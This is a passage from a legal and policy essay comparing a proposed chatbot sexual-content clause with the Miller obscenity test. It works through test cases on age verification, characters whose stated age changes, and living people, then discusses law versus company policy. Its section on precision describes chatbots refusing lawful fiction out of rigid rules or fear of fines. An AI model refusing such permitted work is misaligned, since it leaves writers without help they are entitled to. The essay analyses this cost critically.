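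6. A stated purpose does not unlock explicit text. The model may correct explicit writing about adults that a user supplies, without adding sexual detail, unless the user appears to be under 18.
7. When a scene reaches a limit, the model stops there, names the rule, and offers to continue in a permitted way. Earlier replies do not give permission for later ones.
8. Developers may make the defaults stricter but not looser. Nobody may switch off the limits on minors, and only the living person depicted may lift the limit in rule 5.

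### Five test cases

| Case | The clause | The *Miller* test alone |
|---|---|---|
| A novelist's explicit love scene | Allows it if the novelist has verified her age and turned on explicit text | Almost certainly lawful, because jurors would judge the whole novel |
| An explicit scene between Marta and the traveller, with a verified adult | Allows it if the user has turned on explicit text | Almost certainly lawful |
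| The same scene, with a user of unknown age | Allows the romance but stops before explicit detail | Almost certainly lawful if the user is an adult; less certain if the user is a child |
| A sexual scene with a character whose stated age has changed | Refuses, unless the character grew up within the story | Depends on the detail, the offensiveness and the value of the whole story |
| Sexual roleplay as a named living person | Refuses without that person's agreement | Almost certainly lawful if the scene is consensual and between adults |

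The clause is stricter than *Miller* for the novelist. However good her book is, the model would refuse to write the scene until she proved her age. Until then, it would only correct a draft she had written herself. Once she has proved her age, though, nobody has to decide whether her work has serious value. A first-person novel counts as narration because its narrator is not speaking to the user. People who build adult chatbots already draw a similar distinction. Niu (2026) studied 376 of these chatbots on the platform FlowGPT and found that roleplay characters and story generators were separate types.

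For a verified adult, the clause and *Miller* lead to the same result in Marta's case, but the model can apply the clause before it writes anything, while a jury would decide only after a prosecution. The clause also doesn't require a plot, so twelve explicit turns with no river and no map are acceptable. This avoids most of the argument about padding and the size of the work.

When the user's age is unknown, the clause is a compromise. An adult who declines an age check loses the explicit scene, while a fifteen-year-old whom the provider has not identified as a minor can still read Marta's line that she wants the traveller to stay. New York's list of banned features would forbid even that line, so an operator there would need a stricter version. The ordinary *Miller* test has no separate rule for readers of unknown age. In Darrin Miller's case, however, the recipient's age helped to make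 a letter obscene, so a jury might be more likely to find the text obscene if the user proved to be a child.

Suppose Ilse's description gives her age as twenty-four. At turn 60 the user writes that she is sixteen, the model refuses a love scene, and at turn 64 the user changes her back to twenty-four. Under the rule on characters' ages, the model keeps refusing, because no time has passed in the story. If the story had instead begun with Ilse at sixteen and followed her for fifteen years, the rule would allow a love scene at thirty-one. The rule would also block the scene for a user who typed 16 when she meant 61. Under *Miller*, jurors could treat Ilse's youth as a reason to find the scene offensive, but the test gives them no rule for choosing between two stated ages.

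The clause and the *Miller* test differ most in how they treat living people. If a fan asks a chatbot to play the performer Vanniall, the clause requires refusal however the request is labelled, whereas the *Miller* test has no element that concerns who is depicted. Even so, prosecutors have moved towards protecting individuals. *The Myth Revisited* found that state obscenity cases increasingly concern intimate material made or shared without a participant's consent. In one North Carolina case, a man circulated sexual photographs of himself and his former girlfriend. Those prosecutions depended on real intimate images, so they offer little help to someone a chatbot imitates only in words.

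### The price of precision

The clause's firm limits would rule out some good writing. A novelist could not get a restrained account of two seventeen-year-olds spending their first night together, although many published novels contain one and *Romeo and Juliet* implies one. A survivor could not get help describing abuse she suffered as a child if the passage amounted to a sexual scene. A satirist could not get help inventing an affair between two living politicians, even though the First Amendment would probably protect the joke.

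An exception for serious work would protect these writers, but it would require deciding which work is serious, which is the question the clause is meant to avoid. Filters also make many of their mistakes when applying exceptions.

A wholly flexible rule, such as one allowing sexual text "where the story justifies it", could permit every example above, but neither users nor developers could predict the result. Two moderators might disagree about the same scene. *The Myth Revisited* cites Kendra Albert's argument that uncertainty about community standards has led producers of pornography to censor themselves, often avoiding material much milder than what courts have found obscene. A company that fears a large fine has the same reason to refuse a lawful love scene.

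Parts of the clause are vague too. Readers may disagree about whether a metaphor counts as "physical detail" and whether they recognise a living person. The clause also omits coercion between adult characters, which most company policies restrict. A flat ban would exclude serious novels about assault, so a company that added a rule would again have to choose between refusing legitimate fiction and relying on judgment.

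### What belongs in law and what in company policy

Rules with heavy penalties need clear wording, because people who cannot tell what is illegal will avoid much lawful speech. This is a reason to put only a few parts of the clause into law. A legislature could ban explicit text for users a company knows are children, with an exception for text of serious value, as *Ginsberg* and *Miller* imply. It could also prohibit services from offering sexual roleplay in which the model speaks as a child, as Texas has done.

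Living people also need a legal right, since they have no contract with the provider and may never have used its product. A law could let them demand that a provider stop offering sexual roleplay in their likeness. The law would need exceptions for satire and commentary, which a provider's own policy could leave out.

The definition of explicit text, the treatment of drift and the limits for users of unknown age fit better in company policy. These depend on how the product works, and a company can correct them when they cause foolish refusals. Limits on chaste romance, such as OpenAI's ban on first-person romance with teenagers, also suit companies better, because a state could not rely much on *Paxton* to defend them.

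Design duties fall between the two. A law can require a provider to assess risks, as Britain plans to do for more chatbots, without dictating what a character says. If the duty is open-ended, the regulator should publish examples and give companies time to fix a problem before fining them, as Texas does by allowing 60 days.

Legislators could also make company policies more useful without writing them. Fraser and colleagues consider OpenAI a world leader in addressing unhealthy relationships with chatbots, but find its self-regulation weak on transparency and accountability. A law could require companies to publish their rules, tell users which rule a blocked scene broke, and let them challenge mistaken judgments about age. A chatbot might still refuse the novelist halfway through her chapter, but she would know whether to prove her age, change the scene or use another service.
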